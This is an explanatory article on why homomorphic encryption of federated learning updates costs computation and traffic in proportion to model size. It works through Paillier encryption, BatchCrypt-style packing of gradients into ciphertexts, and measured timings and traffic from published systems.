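# The cost of homomorphic encryption for training updates, and why it grows with the number of model parameters

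## What is encrypted in a training round, and how the cost is counted

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together without sharing their data. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them into a new shared model. Homomorphic encryption methods let a computer do arithmetic on values it cannot read. If the clients encrypt their changes this way, the server can add them up without learning what any client sent.

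Homomorphic encryption adds computation and network traffic to each training round. For this purpose, a neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a client has to send an update for every parameter it trained. An encrypted number takes up more space than a plain one and takes longer to prepare, so both computation and traffic increase with the number of parameters, P.

### One round, step by step

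McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google, with phones and tablets in mind. Their algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each of them trains it for a few passes over its own data and returns the new weights, and the server takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

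w_new = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k is the weights from client k, n_k is the number of training examples that client holds, and n is the total across all participating clients. A client can instead send gradients, which give the direction and amount to move each parameter. Either way, its message, called the update, contains one number per parameter. In McMahan and colleagues' tests, letting clients train longer between messages cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending a gradient after every step.

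Encryption adds a few steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *BatchCrypt*, describe them for FATE, a federated learning framework from the Chinese bank WeBank. Before the first round one client generates a pair of keys and passes it to the other clients. The server never receives the secret key. A round then goes like this:

1. *Local training.* Each client computes its update on its own data, unencrypted.
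2. *Encryption.* The client encrypts the update with the public key.
3. *Upload.* The client sends the resulting ciphertexts (encrypted objects) to the server.
4. *Aggregation.* The server waits for all the clients, then adds the ciphertexts position by position: everyone's first with everyone's first, and so on.
5. *Download.* The server sends the encrypted sum back to every client.
6. *Decryption.* Each client decrypts the sum with the secret key and updates its copy of the model.

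Training itself can take up the smallest part of a round. Zhang and colleagues timed nine clients in five data centres that encrypted their updates with Paillier, a 1999 scheme for adding encrypted integers. A client spent around 60 per cent of each round encrypting and 20 per cent decrypting. Data transfer and waiting took most of the rest, and computing the gradients took less than half a per cent.

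A client can multiply its update by its averaging weight, n_k / n, before encrypting it, so that the server only has to add the encrypted updates. In *FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023), the server instead multiplies the ciphertexts by the weights. This adds an operation but lets the server hide the weights from the clients.

### Why the clients encrypt

A client computes its update from private data, and the update retains traces of that data. McMahan and colleagues noted that with a simple word-counting model, the non-zero entries of a gradient show exactly which words a user typed. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in batches of up to 128 from plain updates, with a server that followed the protocol and only inspected what it received. Their attack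 needs a network whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that every input feeds every unit. By contrast, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied another family of attacks and concluded that such a server seems unlikely to reconstruct data from modern image models in realistic configurations. The danger therefore depends a good deal on the model and the training set-up, and a client may not know in advance which case it is in. That doubt can be enough to stop a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a pilot by two Swedish healthcare providers to predict readmissions after heart failure, which went no further once the national privacy authority concluded that the model weights might expose patient data.

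Clients can hide their updates with less computing and traffic than homomorphic encryption needs by adding random masks that cancel out when the server sums all the updates. *SecFD-FL* (2026), a system for forecasting the load from charging electric vehicles, does this with no extra traffic per round and about 10 milliseconds of computing per client. Unlike with homomorphic encryption, though, the server sees the sum. Zhang and colleagues argue that banks and hospitals will not accept this, since the server may be a rented cloud machine and the sums reveal the trained model. Jin and colleagues add that masking works poorly when clients drop out mid-round.

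The clients decrypt the sum of their updates every round, so encryption does not hide it from them. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that one curious client can recover other clients' sentences word for word from the combined update of a language model. With only two clients, each can find the other's update by subtracting its own from the sum. Encryption therefore protects updates only from the server and from anyone eavesdropping on the connection, and this protection fails if the server colludes with a client that holds the key.

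### The four operations

A homomorphic encryption scheme consists of four operations:

- *Key generation* takes a chosen level of security and produces a public key, for encrypting, and a secret key, for decrypting.
- *Encryption* takes the public key and a plain value and produces a ciphertext.
- *Evaluation* takes ciphertexts and a function, such as addition, and produces a new ciphertext that holds the function's result. It does not need the secret key.
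- *Decryption* takes the secret key and a ciphertext and returns the plain value.

Suppose one client's update for some parameter is 3 and another's is 5. Both encrypt, and the server evaluates an addition on two objects that look to it like random data. Whoever holds the secret key can then decrypt the result and get 8:

Dec(sk, Eval(+, Enc(pk, 3), Enc(pk, 5))) = 8

Here pk is the public key and sk the secret key. The client divides the 8 by two if it wants the average.

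The Paillier scheme can add encrypted numbers. The newer lattice-based schemes CKKS (for real numbers, with a small error) and BFV (for exact integers) can also multiply them, though multiplication takes more computation. Federated averaging needs little beyond addition, so it is relatively easy to do under encryption. Running the training itself under encryption would be far harder. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026), in *HE-OFT*, call this impractical for the pretrained models they use, because gradient steps need long chains of encrypted multiplications. They leave all the learning to the clients, which work on unencrypted numbers. The cost counted here is therefore that of encrypting, sending, adding and decrypting updates.

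### Counting ciphertexts

One ciphertext can carry a single parameter or thousands of them, depending on the scheme and on how the client packs its values. Let s be the number of values per ciphertext and c the size of one ciphertext in bytes. In each round a client uploads

⌈P / s⌉ × c bytes,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With K clients taking part in each round, and T rounds, the server receives

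T × K × ⌈P / s⌉ × c bytes

over the whole training. The encrypted sum consists of the same number of ciphertexts as one client's update, and every client downloads a copy, so downloads roughly double the total.

Computing time also scales with the number of ciphertexts. Each client encrypts its update into ⌈P / s⌉ ciphertexts and later decrypts the same number, regardless of how many other clients there are. The server performs (K − 1) × ⌈P / s⌉ additions, so only the server's work grows with the number of clients.

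In this example, 10 clients train a model with 10,000 parameters over 100 rounds. An unencrypted update takes 40,000 bytes, at 32 bits (4 bytes) per number. The ciphertext sizes in the table are invented.

| | One value per ciphertext (s = 1) | 4,096 values per ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one ciphertext (c) | 500 bytes | 250,000 bytes |
| Ciphertexts per update | 10,000 | 3 |
| Upload per client per round | 5 MB | 0.75 MB |
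| Encrypted size divided by 32-bit size | 125 | 18.75 |
| All uploads, 10 clients, 100 rounds | 5 GB | 750 MB |

Each ciphertext in the right-hand column is 500 times larger, but the upload is almost seven times smaller because it uses fewer bytes per value (c / s).

The table lists 3 ciphertexts because 10,000 divided by 4,096 is 2.44, which has to be rounded up to a whole number. The last ciphertext carries 1,808 values and has room for 2,288 more, but it is as large as each of the other two and takes as long to encrypt. The model could therefore grow to 12,288 parameters without needing another ciphertext. One parameter beyond that would require a fourth, adding a quarter of a megabyte to every upload.

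Measured sizes also rise in steps of whole ciphertexts. Jin and colleagues packed 4,096 values into each ciphertext. A linear model with 101 parameters produced 266 KB of encrypted data, a model with 5,609 parameters produced 532 KB, and one with 79,510 parameters produced 5.20 MB. These sizes correspond to one, two and twenty ciphertexts of 266 KB, which matches the formula. For the smallest model, the encrypted file was about 240 times the size of the plain one.

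Rounding hardly matters for large models, because a client that packs all its values in one sequence wastes less than one ciphertext per update. With 10 million parameters and s = 4,096, it sends 2,442 ciphertexts, with well under 0.1% of the places empty. At this scale the cost is effectively linear in P, with slope c / s. But a client that encrypts each layer separately rounds up once per layer, so ten layers of 1,000 parameters would need ten ciphertexts instead of three. FedML-HE avoids this by flattening the whole model into one list before encrypting.

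Some software adjusts the ciphertext to fit the data, so c also changes in steps. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (Emmaka and Tran, 2025) used a library that sets a ciphertext's capacity to a power of two. With 65,536 values, which filled the ciphertext, a client uploaded about 6.3 MB, an expansion factor (encrypted size divided by unencrypted size) of 12. Near 4,095 values, the factor was about 24 because many places in the ciphertext were empty. Both factors are relative to 64-bit unencrypted numbers. Relative to 32-bit numbers, which are more common in neural networks, the same uploads have factors of 24 and 48, so an expansion factor is hard to interpret without knowing the number format.

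The charging forecaster *SecFD-FL* is a small real example. Its model has 46,860 parameters, which take up 183 KB at 32 bits. Over 50 rounds, five clients send and receive a total of 89.4 MB without encryption. With ciphertexts like those of Jin and colleagues, each update would fill 12 ciphertexts and take about 3.2 MB, raising the total to roughly 1.5 GB. That is still a modest download for an office, but the same factor of 17 would apply to a model a thousand times larger.

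### Three places to save

The formula gives three ways to reduce the cost. Clients can send fewer values, either by training fewer parameters or by encrypting only some of them. They can also lower the number of bytes per value, c / s, by fitting more values into each ciphertext or making the ciphertexts smaller. Finally, faster arithmetic or better hardware can reduce the time spent on each ciphertext, though the amount of data sent stays the same. (Fewer rounds also help, but they would help just as much without encryption.) The first two methods both make the upload smaller, but only lowering c / s changes the slope of the line that plots upload size against the number of values sent. If a client sends fewer values and later trains more parameters, its upload grows again at the same rate as before.

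In HE-OFT, clients encrypt only the last layer of the model, which has 768 values for each class the model can recognise. For 100 classes, that makes 76,800 values, which fit into five ciphertexts that can hold 16,384 values each. Encrypting the underlying image model, which has about 86 million parameters, would take more than 5,000 ciphertexts.

*LoRA* (2021) introduced the low-rank adapter, the usual way to train fewer values in a language model. The adapter is a pair of small trained matrices whose product is added to a large, frozen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, an adapter of rank 8 (the shorter dimension of each small matrix) has 65,536 parameters, while the full matrix has 16.8 million.

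Adapters reduce the amount of data to encrypt, but their updates still need encryption because they can reveal training text. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) reconstructed private training text almost perfectly from adapter updates alone, though only for one common adapter design.

### Organisations and phones

Whether a given number of bytes is a problem depends on who the clients are. Researchers distinguish cross-silo federated learning, where each client is an organisation such as a bank or a hospital, from cross-device federated learning, where the clients are phones or other small devices. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) puts the number of clients at two to hundreds in the cross-silo case and up to millions in the cross-device case. Organisations usually have data centres and reliable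 connections. Phones generally use wi-fi or something slower, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019). McMahan and colleagues assumed that devices would upload at 1 MB per second or less and take part only while charging, a few times a day.

Jin and colleagues tested three connections between organisations: 5 GB per second inside a data centre, 592 MB per second between centres in one region, and 15.6 MB per second between the western United States and northern Europe. An encrypted update of 1 GB would take 0.2 seconds to send over the fastest, under 2 seconds within the region and about 64 seconds across the Atlantic. In their measurements, encryption had a limited effect on training time over the two faster connections and an enormous effect over the slowest. A phone sending the same update at 1 MB per second, about a fifteenth of the slowest connection's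 speed, would need almost 17 minutes in every round.

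## Paillier encryption with one number per ciphertext, 1999 to 2019

When WeBank built FATE, it used Paillier encryption, which was already twenty years old. Paillier (1999), in *Public-Key Cryptosystems Based on Composite Degree Residuosity Classes*, suggested using the scheme for voting, watermarking and secret sharing. Within a year, Damgård (2000) applied it to electronic elections in *Efficient Protocols based on Probabilistic Encryption using Composite Degree Residue Classes*. Each encrypted number takes up half a kilobyte. This hardly matters for a voter, who encrypts one or a few small numbers, but a client in federated learning encrypts millions of numbers in every round.

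### How the scheme works

The key holder picks two large primes, p and q, and publishes their product n = pq. In a "2,048-bit key", n is 2,048 bits long. The secret key is λ, the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1, which is easy to compute from p and q but not from n alone.

*Encryption.* To encrypt a whole number m between 0 and n − 1, a client picks a random r below n that shares no factor with it and computes

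c = g^m × r^n mod n²

where "mod n²" means keeping only the remainder after division by n², and g is a public number. A common choice is g = 1 + n. Then g^m simplifies to 1 + mn, because every further term of the expansion is a multiple of n² and drops out. The factor 1 + mn carries the message and r^n hides it.

*Addition.* The server multiplies two ciphertexts:

c₁ × c₂ = g^(m₁ + m₂) × (r₁r₂)^n mod n²

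The exponents of g add up, so the result is a valid encryption of m₁ + m₂, with r₁r₂ as its random number.

To decrypt c, the key holder raises it to the power λ. The random factor becomes r^(nλ), which leaves a remainder of 1 for any r, so the result is 1 + λmn. Subtracting 1 and dividing by n gives λm, and dividing by λ (modulo n) gives m.

With p = 5 and q = 7, n is 35, n² is 1,225, λ is 12 and g is 36. Two clients want to add 3 and 5:

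1. The first client picks r = 2 and computes 106 × 2³⁵ mod 1,225 = 683.
2. The second picks r = 3 and computes 176 × 3³⁵ mod 1,225 = 257.
3. The server multiplies: 683 × 257 = 175,531, which leaves a remainder of 356.
4. The key holder computes 356¹² mod 1,225 = 911, and then (911 − 1) / 35 = 26. Dividing by 12 modulo 35 is the same as multiplying by 3, since 12 × 3 = 36 leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 78, or 8 after removing multiples of 35.

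If the first client had picked r = 4, its 3 would have encrypted to 44 instead of 683, so the server cannot tell when two clients send the same value. Sums above 34 wrap around in this tiny example (20 + 20 gives 5), but a real key leaves far more room than any sum of gradients needs. Gradients can also be negative or fractional, so clients scale them up to whole numbers and use the top of the range to represent negative ones. In this example, −4 becomes 31.

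### Why a gradient grows 128 times

A Paillier ciphertext is a remainder modulo n², where n is the public modulus, and n² has twice as many bits as n. With a 2,048-bit key, every ciphertext therefore takes 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes, even if it encrypts a zero. An unencrypted gradient value usually takes 32 bits, so the expansion factor is 4,096 / 32 = 128.

The ciphertext is 128 times as large as the 32-bit number it encrypts, which is a factor of 2 from randomness multiplied by a factor of 64 from unused space. Randomness doubles the size because each message needs a huge number of possible ciphertexts, and this takes about as many bits as the message space itself. The unused space arises because a 2,048-bit plaintext has room for 64 numbers of 32 bits, and a client that encrypts one number at a time uses only one of those places. Zhang and colleagues built BatchCrypt to fill the unused places.

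In their text, though, Zhang and colleagues put the expansion at 64, because they take a ciphertext to be about as long as the key. Paillier lists it as twice as long, and their own measurements agree with him. When they encrypted the same values with longer keys, each additional 1,024 bits of key added about 270 bytes per value. A ciphertext twice the length of the key should grow by 256 bytes, and one of equal length by only 128. (A factor of 64 would be right for 64-bit numbers.)

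Compressing the values first doesn't reduce the encrypted size if each value still gets its own ciphertext. *SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reduces every value in an update to a single bit, then encrypts each bit separately with a 2,048-bit key. The paper lists 14 MB of communication both with and without encryption, so it appears to omit the increase in size from encryption. The uncompressed update is 450 MB, or about 112 million values, so at 512 bytes per ciphertext the encrypted update would be roughly 58 GB.

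### What unpacked Paillier cost in FATE

Zhang and colleagues timed nine clients in Tokyo, Hong Kong, London, Virginia and Oregon, with the server in Oregon. Each client was a rented Amazon machine with 16 virtual processors. The clients trained a small network on images of clothing (FMNIST), the image model AlexNet on photographs (CIFAR) and a text generator on Shakespeare (LSTM), all with FATE's default 2,048-bit keys. The waiting time in the table includes data transfer, and the traffic is the total for all nine clients in both directions.

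| | FMNIST | CIFAR | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 101,770 | 1.25 million | 4.02 million |
| Time per iteration | 211.9 s | 2,725.7 s | 8,777.7 s |
| Slowdown against no encryption | 96× | 135× | 154× |
| Client: encrypting | 126 s | 1,558 s | 5,077 s |
| Client: waiting | 40 s | 653 s | 2,092 s |
| Client: decrypting | 46 s | 511 s | 1,605 s |
| Traffic, encrypted | 1.1 GB | 13.1 GB | 44.1 GB |
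| Traffic, unencrypted | 6.98 MB | 85.89 MB | 275.93 MB |

Encryption took about 1.25 milliseconds per parameter for all three models. The LSTM has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest model, so its clients took 40 times as long to encrypt their updates.

Traffic also grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Unencrypted updates take 4 bytes per parameter for each client in each direction, matching the formula in the previous section. Encrypted updates take 625 to 654 bytes, of which the ciphertext accounts for 512. Much of the rest is data that FATE attaches to every encrypted number, such as the exponent from the scaling step and a copy of the public key. Because of this overhead, the measured traffic grew by a factor of more than 150, compared with 128 for the ciphertexts alone.

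In a later comparison, Zhang and colleagues give 5.5, 9.8 and 12.8 seconds for an unencrypted iteration of the three models. Against those figures, encryption slowed training by factors of about 39, 278 and 686, though these factors are less certain than the encrypted training times.

The server did comparatively little work. For the LSTM, it spent 736 of 8,519 seconds adding ciphertexts and about 6,000 waiting for clients. Adding two ciphertexts takes one multiplication modulo n², whereas encryption takes thousands of multiplications because it raises r to a 2,048-bit exponent. Paillier estimated that encryption takes 20,480 multiplications of 2,048-bit numbers and decryption takes 3,072. Decryption takes less computation because the key holder knows p and q and can work with shorter numbers.

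He also pointed out that a client can compute r^n in advance, since it does not depend on the message. With g = 1 + n, this leaves very little work once the gradient is ready. But each r^n can be used for only one ciphertext, so the total work stays the same, and the clients in these tests could compute these values in advance only while waiting, which took up a fifth to a quarter of each iteration.

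On these machines, computing was a bigger obstacle than the network. A client that needs 1.25 milliseconds per ciphertext produces about 0.4 MB of encrypted data per second, less than even a phone can upload. In *Efficient Federated Learning with Low-Rank Updates under Homomorphic Encryption*, Ahmed, Alsharkawy and colleagues (2026) give the example of the image model ResNet-18, which at 2 MB per second takes 22 seconds to upload unencrypted and nearly 45 minutes encrypted with Paillier. Encrypting its roughly 11 million parameters at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured would take almost four hours.

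An iteration in these tests was a single training step on 64 or 128 examples per client, and a full training run needs thousands of them. Zhang and colleagues projected the totals:

| | FMNIST | CIFAR | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time, encrypted | 122.5 hours | 9,496 hours | 8,484 hours |
| Training time, unencrypted | 3.2 hours | 34.2 hours | 12.3 hours |
| Traffic, encrypted | 2.2 TB | 16.4 TB | 15.3 TB |
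| Cloud bill, encrypted | $1,126 | $83,550 | $74,670 |

The CIFAR model, which is small by current standards, would have taken 13 months. At the prices Zhang and colleagues used, machine rental makes up about 99 per cent of the bill for the two larger models, although they warn of "skyrocketing" data charges. Federated averaging would reduce all these totals. Ahmed and colleagues calculate that in their set-up, sending gradients after every step would take 78 times as many exchanges as federated averaging.

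WeBank's staff told Zhang and colleagues that encrypting gradients added too much overhead for most of the bank's federated learning applications. The bank therefore limited federated learning to projects with looser privacy requirements, such as training across its own departments or with trusted partners.

### Longer keys

Zhang and colleagues also encrypted and decrypted 900,000 numbers with three key lengths on one of the client machines:

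| Key length | Encryption | Decryption | Encrypted size | Bytes per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 217 s | 69 s | 288 MB | 335 |
| 2,048 bits | 1,153 s | 357 s | 527 MB | 614 |
| 3,072 bits | 3,111 s | 994 s | 755 MB | 879 |

Size grows roughly linearly with key length, but time grows much faster, although they describe both as linear. Doubling the key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits made encryption 5.3 times slower, and tripling it made encryption 14 times slower, so time grew as roughly the 2.4th power of the key length. A longer key needs more multiplications, and each involves longer numbers. By Paillier's estimates, time should grow as the third power, but he assumed simple long multiplication, and software has faster methods for numbers of this size.

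A 1,024-bit key would therefore save a great deal, but it is no longer safe. Anyone who can factor n can compute λ and decrypt every update. The RSA cryptosystem uses the same kind of number, so advances in factoring RSA keys also threaten Paillier. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which Weis found in September with the AI model Claude. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys, but added that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. Zhang and colleagues had already given 2,048 bits as the minimum for 2019.

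Even a long key may not protect updates permanently. A large quantum computer could factor n, which would let an eavesdropper decrypt ciphertexts stored today. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and called for a faster move to post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Whether or not those weaknesses extend to factoring, Paillier is not a post-quantum scheme, while CKKS and BFV do not depend on factoring.

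### Extrapolating to seven billion parameters

Both costs are linear in P, so they can be extrapolated to a model with 6.74 billion parameters, the size of a language model that researchers later encrypted with CKKS. Nobody is known to have encrypted an update of that size with Paillier in this way. With 2,048-bit keys and one value per ciphertext, a single update would take up about 3.5 TB, compared with 27 GB unencrypted. At 1.28 milliseconds per value, encrypting it on the machine that Zhang and colleagues used would take 100 days, and decrypting the sum would take another 31. A 3,072-bit key would raise the encryption time to 270 days and the size to 5.2 TB.

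Graphics processors can reduce the encryption time. Litchev and Ouyang (2026), in *Batched Paillier-Based Hamming-Distance Computation over Binary Embeddings*, timed 2,048-bit encryption in batches of 10,000 on an ordinary desktop computer. The main processor, encrypting one at a time with little tuning, took 10.5 milliseconds per ciphertext, and the graphics card took 0.27 milliseconds. A modified version of the scheme, with precomputed tables and a shorter secret exponent, took 0.023 milliseconds, but Litchev and Ouyang offer no security proof for their changes.

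At that last speed, encrypting 6.74 billion values would take less than two days. The update would still be 3.5 TB, and sending it over the 15.6 MB per second transatlantic connection that Jin and colleagues tested would take another two and a half days.

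## Packing many gradients into one Paillier ciphertext, 2020

Nearly all of that 3.5 TB is unused space. The obvious remedy is to write many gradients one after another as a single long number, which can have up to 2,047 bits with a 2,048-bit key, and encrypt that. *Private Weighted Sum Aggregation* (2020) gives the general formula for packing values y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, each l bits long:

y₁ + y₂ × 2^l + y₃ × 2^(2l) + …

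Adding two such numbers adds the values position by position, so the server can aggregate packed ciphertexts just as it aggregates single ones. This works only while every sum fits into its field, the stretch of digits that belongs to one value. For example, with fields of two decimal digits, one client packs 40 and 70 as 4070, and another packs 20 and 50 as 2050. The total is 6120, which reads as 61 and 20 instead of 60 and 120, because the second field overflowed and carried a 1 into the first.

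### Why gradients do not simply concatenate

Gradients are floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a sign, an exponent and a string of digits. To add two of them, it first shifts one so that the exponents match, but the server can't shift a single value inside a ciphertext. Earlier work on encrypted databases avoided this problem by grouping numbers with the same exponent. Zhang and colleagues point out that gradients can't be grouped this way because they have to stay in the order of the parameters they belong to.

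The client therefore has to turn its gradients into whole numbers first, a step called quantisation. A common method maps the range from −1 to 1 onto the whole numbers from 0 to 255, so −0.0079 becomes 126 and −0.9921 becomes 1. The server adds them to get 127, and the client converts this back as 127 × 2/255 − 2, or about −1.

The 2 that the client subtracts at the end is the number of clients, so the client has to know how many updates went into the sum. A worse problem is that every quantised value is positive, so gradients that should cancel out add up instead. A gradient of zero becomes 128, and two of them make 256, which overflows an 8-bit field. The client can't tell afterwards whether the true sum was too high or too low. In one earlier design that Zhang and colleagues describe, somebody had to decrypt the packed values after a few additions and encrypt them again.

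### How BatchCrypt packs an update

BatchCrypt is their solution, built as an add-on to FATE. A client goes through these steps for each layer of the network:

1. *Clipping.* The client replaces any gradient above a threshold α with α, and any below −α with −α.
2. *Scaling.* With m clients, it sets the range for quantisation to m times α in each direction, so that the sum of everyone's clipped gradients still fits.
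3. *Quantisation.* It maps the positive half of this range onto 0 to 2^r − 1 and the negative half onto −(2^r − 1) to 0, in equal steps. Values between two steps go up or down at random, with odds that make the average come out right.
4. *Signs.* It writes each result in two's complement, the form in which ordinary processors store negative numbers, with two sign bits. These are 00 for a positive number and 11 for a negative one. If two values overflow, the bits come out as 01 or 10, which shows the direction.
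5. *Padding.* It puts a few zeros between neighbouring values to catch carries.
6. *Encryption.* It joins the fields into one long integer and encrypts that with Paillier.

The range in step 3 has to be symmetric. If a client mapped −1 to −128 and 1 to 127, the two would add up to −1 instead of cancelling out. The quantization intervals also have to be equal so that the server can add the results. Unequal intervals would compress gradients better, because most gradients are close to zero.

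### Choosing where to clip

If α is too large, the steps are coarse and every gradient picks up a rounding error. If α is too small, the client cuts off the largest gradients. Zhang and colleagues choose α with a rule they call dACIQ, which minimises the expected squared error from both causes. Apart from the scaling for several clients, the error is roughly

2 × ∫ (x − α)² f(x) dx + Δ² / 6

where the integral runs from α to infinity, f is the bell curve that describes the gradients in a layer, and Δ is the size of one step. The first term is the clipping error, which shrinks as α grows. The second is the rounding error, which grows with the square of α because Δ is proportional to it. With 256 levels, the total is smallest when α is about 3.8 standard deviations, which clips roughly one gradient in 7,000. With 65,536 levels the steps are so fine that the best threshold moves out to about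 5.8 standard deviations.

No single party has all the gradients, so nobody can compute their standard deviation directly. Each client sends the server the largest and smallest gradient in every layer and the number of gradients, and the server estimates the standard deviation from those. This adds almost no traffic, but the server receives each client's extremes unencrypted.

### An addition with negative values

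Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with two clients and gradients between −1 and 1, mapped onto −127 to 127. Each field has 7 value bits, 2 sign bits and 2 padding bits, 11 in all, so moving a value up one field multiplies it by 2¹¹, or 2,048. A negative number is stored as 512 plus that number, so −1 becomes 511. The arrangement below puts their first pair of values in the lower field:

| | Upper field | Lower field | Packed integer |
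|---|---|---|---|
| First client | +1: 00 00 0000001 | −1: 00 11 1111111 | 2,559 |
| Second client | −7: 00 11 1111001 | −126: 00 11 0000010 | 1,034,626 |
| Sum | −6: 00 11 1111010 | −127: 01 11 0000001 | 1,037,185 |

The server handles only encryptions of the numbers in the last column. A client that gets 1,037,185 after decryption divides it by 2,048, which gives 506 with a remainder of 897. The upper field is 506 − 512 = −6. In the lower field, the addition has carried a 1 into the padding. The client drops that 1, which leaves 385, and 385 − 512 = −127. Without padding, the 1 would have been added to the upper field and turned −6 into −5.

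### How many values fit

The number of values per ciphertext is the length of the plaintext divided by the length of a field, rounded down:

s = ⌊plaintext bits / (value bits + sign bits + padding bits)⌋

With 16 value bits, 2 sign bits and 2 padding bits, s is ⌊2,047 / 20⌋ = 102. Zhang and colleagues used 100. A ciphertext still takes up 512 bytes, so each parameter takes up 5.12 bytes instead of 512. That is 1.28 times its size as an unencrypted 32-bit number.

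More clients need wider fields. The sum of m values can be m times as large as any one of them, which takes up to log₂ m extra value bits, and m negative values can produce almost m carries, which takes about as many extra padding bits. If every client keeps its full 16 bits of precision, capacity falls like this:

| Clients | Bits per field | Values per ciphertext | Bytes per value |
|---|---|---|---|
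| 2 | 20 | 102 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 26 | 78 | 6.6 |
| 128 | 32 | 63 | 8.1 |
| 1,024 | 38 | 53 | 9.7 |

The number of values each ciphertext holds falls slowly as clients are added, dropping by about half with 512 times as many clients. BatchCrypt avoids part of this loss through the scaling in step 2, which keeps the fields narrow but makes the quantization steps coarser. With nine clients, each client has about 7,300 quantization steps on either side of zero instead of 65,535.

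BatchCrypt's two padding bits can hold the carries from only four clients. If all nine clients in the tests had a negative value in the same field, a carry of 2 would overflow into the field above. An error of 2 in 65,535 is harmless, but the error grows with the number of clients. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning With GeniBatch*, make the related criticism that two sign bits reveal an overflow but don't prevent it. Their compiler, GeniBatch, works out in advance which operations the server will perform and reserves enough bits for them. In their tests with two participants, packing cut traffic by a factor of about 24, and the factor would still be about 15 after a million additions.

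### What packing saved

Zhang and colleagues repeated their nine-client tests with 16-bit quantisation and 100 values per ciphertext. The speed-ups and traffic reductions are relative to FATE with one value per ciphertext.

| | FMNIST | CIFAR | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per iteration, packed | 9.1 s | 38.5 s | 94.6 s |
| Speed-up | 23× | 71× | 93× |
| Client: encrypting | 1.6 s | 16.6 s | 51.3 s |
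| Reduction in traffic | 66× | 71× | 101× |
| Time per iteration, unencrypted | 5.5 s | 9.8 s | 12.8 s |
| Full training, packed | 8.9 hours | 131 hours | 105 hours |
| Cloud bill, packed | $80 | $1,160 | $930 |

Encryption itself became 79 to 99 times faster for all three models. The smallest model gained the least overall because its clients spent most of each iteration waiting, and packing doesn't reduce the delay in sending messages across an ocean. BatchCrypt also packs each layer separately, so the model's small layers leave more places in its ciphertexts empty. The 101-fold reduction for the LSTM exceeds the number of values per ciphertext because FATE splits large messages into chunks, each with its own overhead, and smaller updates need fewer chunks.

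The CIFAR model would now train in five and a half days instead of 13 months. That is still almost four times as long as without encryption, and the LSTM would take more than eight times as long. As before, Zhang and colleagues projected these totals by simulating the training to count the iterations and multiplying that count by the measured time per iteration.

In the simulations, quantising to 16 bits lowered accuracy on FMNIST from 88.62 to 88.37 per cent and raised it on CIFAR from 73.97 to 74.04 per cent. These results are the basis for the claim that less than 1 per cent of accuracy is lost. The LSTM's final training loss was slightly lower than without quantisation. However, FMNIST needed 68 passes over the data instead of 40, which offsets part of the saving.

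Huang and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect when they trained the image model ResNet-50 between two participants. BatchCrypt reached 62.6 per cent accuracy and GeniBatch 64.9 per cent, in almost the same time per iteration. The researchers attribute BatchCrypt's lower accuracy to its clipping, which GeniBatch doesn't do. Packing without protection against overflow was faster than both but reached only 62.1 per cent.

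### Shorter numbers, larger batches

Fewer bits per value allow more values per ciphertext. To measure the gain, Zhang and colleagues trained the LSTM at three settings:

| Quantisation | Values per ciphertext | Time per iteration | Traffic, all clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 50 | 176 s | 911 MB |
| 16 bits | 100 | 95 s | 446 MB |
| 8 bits | 200 | 58 s | 308 MB |

(A batch of 200 leaves only ten bits per value. That is too few for 8 value bits, 2 sign bits and 2 padding bits, so the 8-bit setting must have had less padding or counted the sign bits among the eight.)

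Packing 100 values into each ciphertext instead of 50 saved 81 seconds, but going from 100 to 200 saved only 37. The total time is roughly a fixed 14 seconds plus a part that halves each time the number of packed values doubles. An unencrypted iteration takes about 13 seconds, so packing more values saves little once encryption adds less than that.

With 8-bit quantisation, the CIFAR model also lost 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the LSTM ended with nearly four times the training loss. The FMNIST model reached its usual accuracy but took 122 passes over the data, three times as many as without quantisation. For these models, about 16 bits was the lowest practical precision, which limited how many gradients could be packed into each ciphertext.

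### A lower slope, but still a line

Packing cuts the LSTM's encryption time from 1.26 milliseconds per parameter to about 0.013, about a hundredth of the original time. The cost is still linear in P. The LSTM has 3.2 times as many parameters as the CIFAR model, and encrypting its update takes 3.1 times as long.

For the 6.74-billion-parameter model, a packed update would be 34.5 GB instead of 3.5 TB. Encrypting it on the test machine would take about a day instead of 100 days, and sending it across the Atlantic at 15.6 MB per second would take 37 minutes instead of two and a half days. An organisation might accept these delays once, but federated training repeats them every round.

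Packing can't do much better than this, because it removes the unused space but not the doubling from randomness. *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (2022) gives an expansion factor of 2 for packed Paillier. In *FLASHE* (2021), Jiang, Wang and Liu measured a factor of 2.4 for fully packed Paillier, compared with about 200 for one value per ciphertext. Their factors would be smaller if they had counted each unencrypted value as 32 bits instead of 20.

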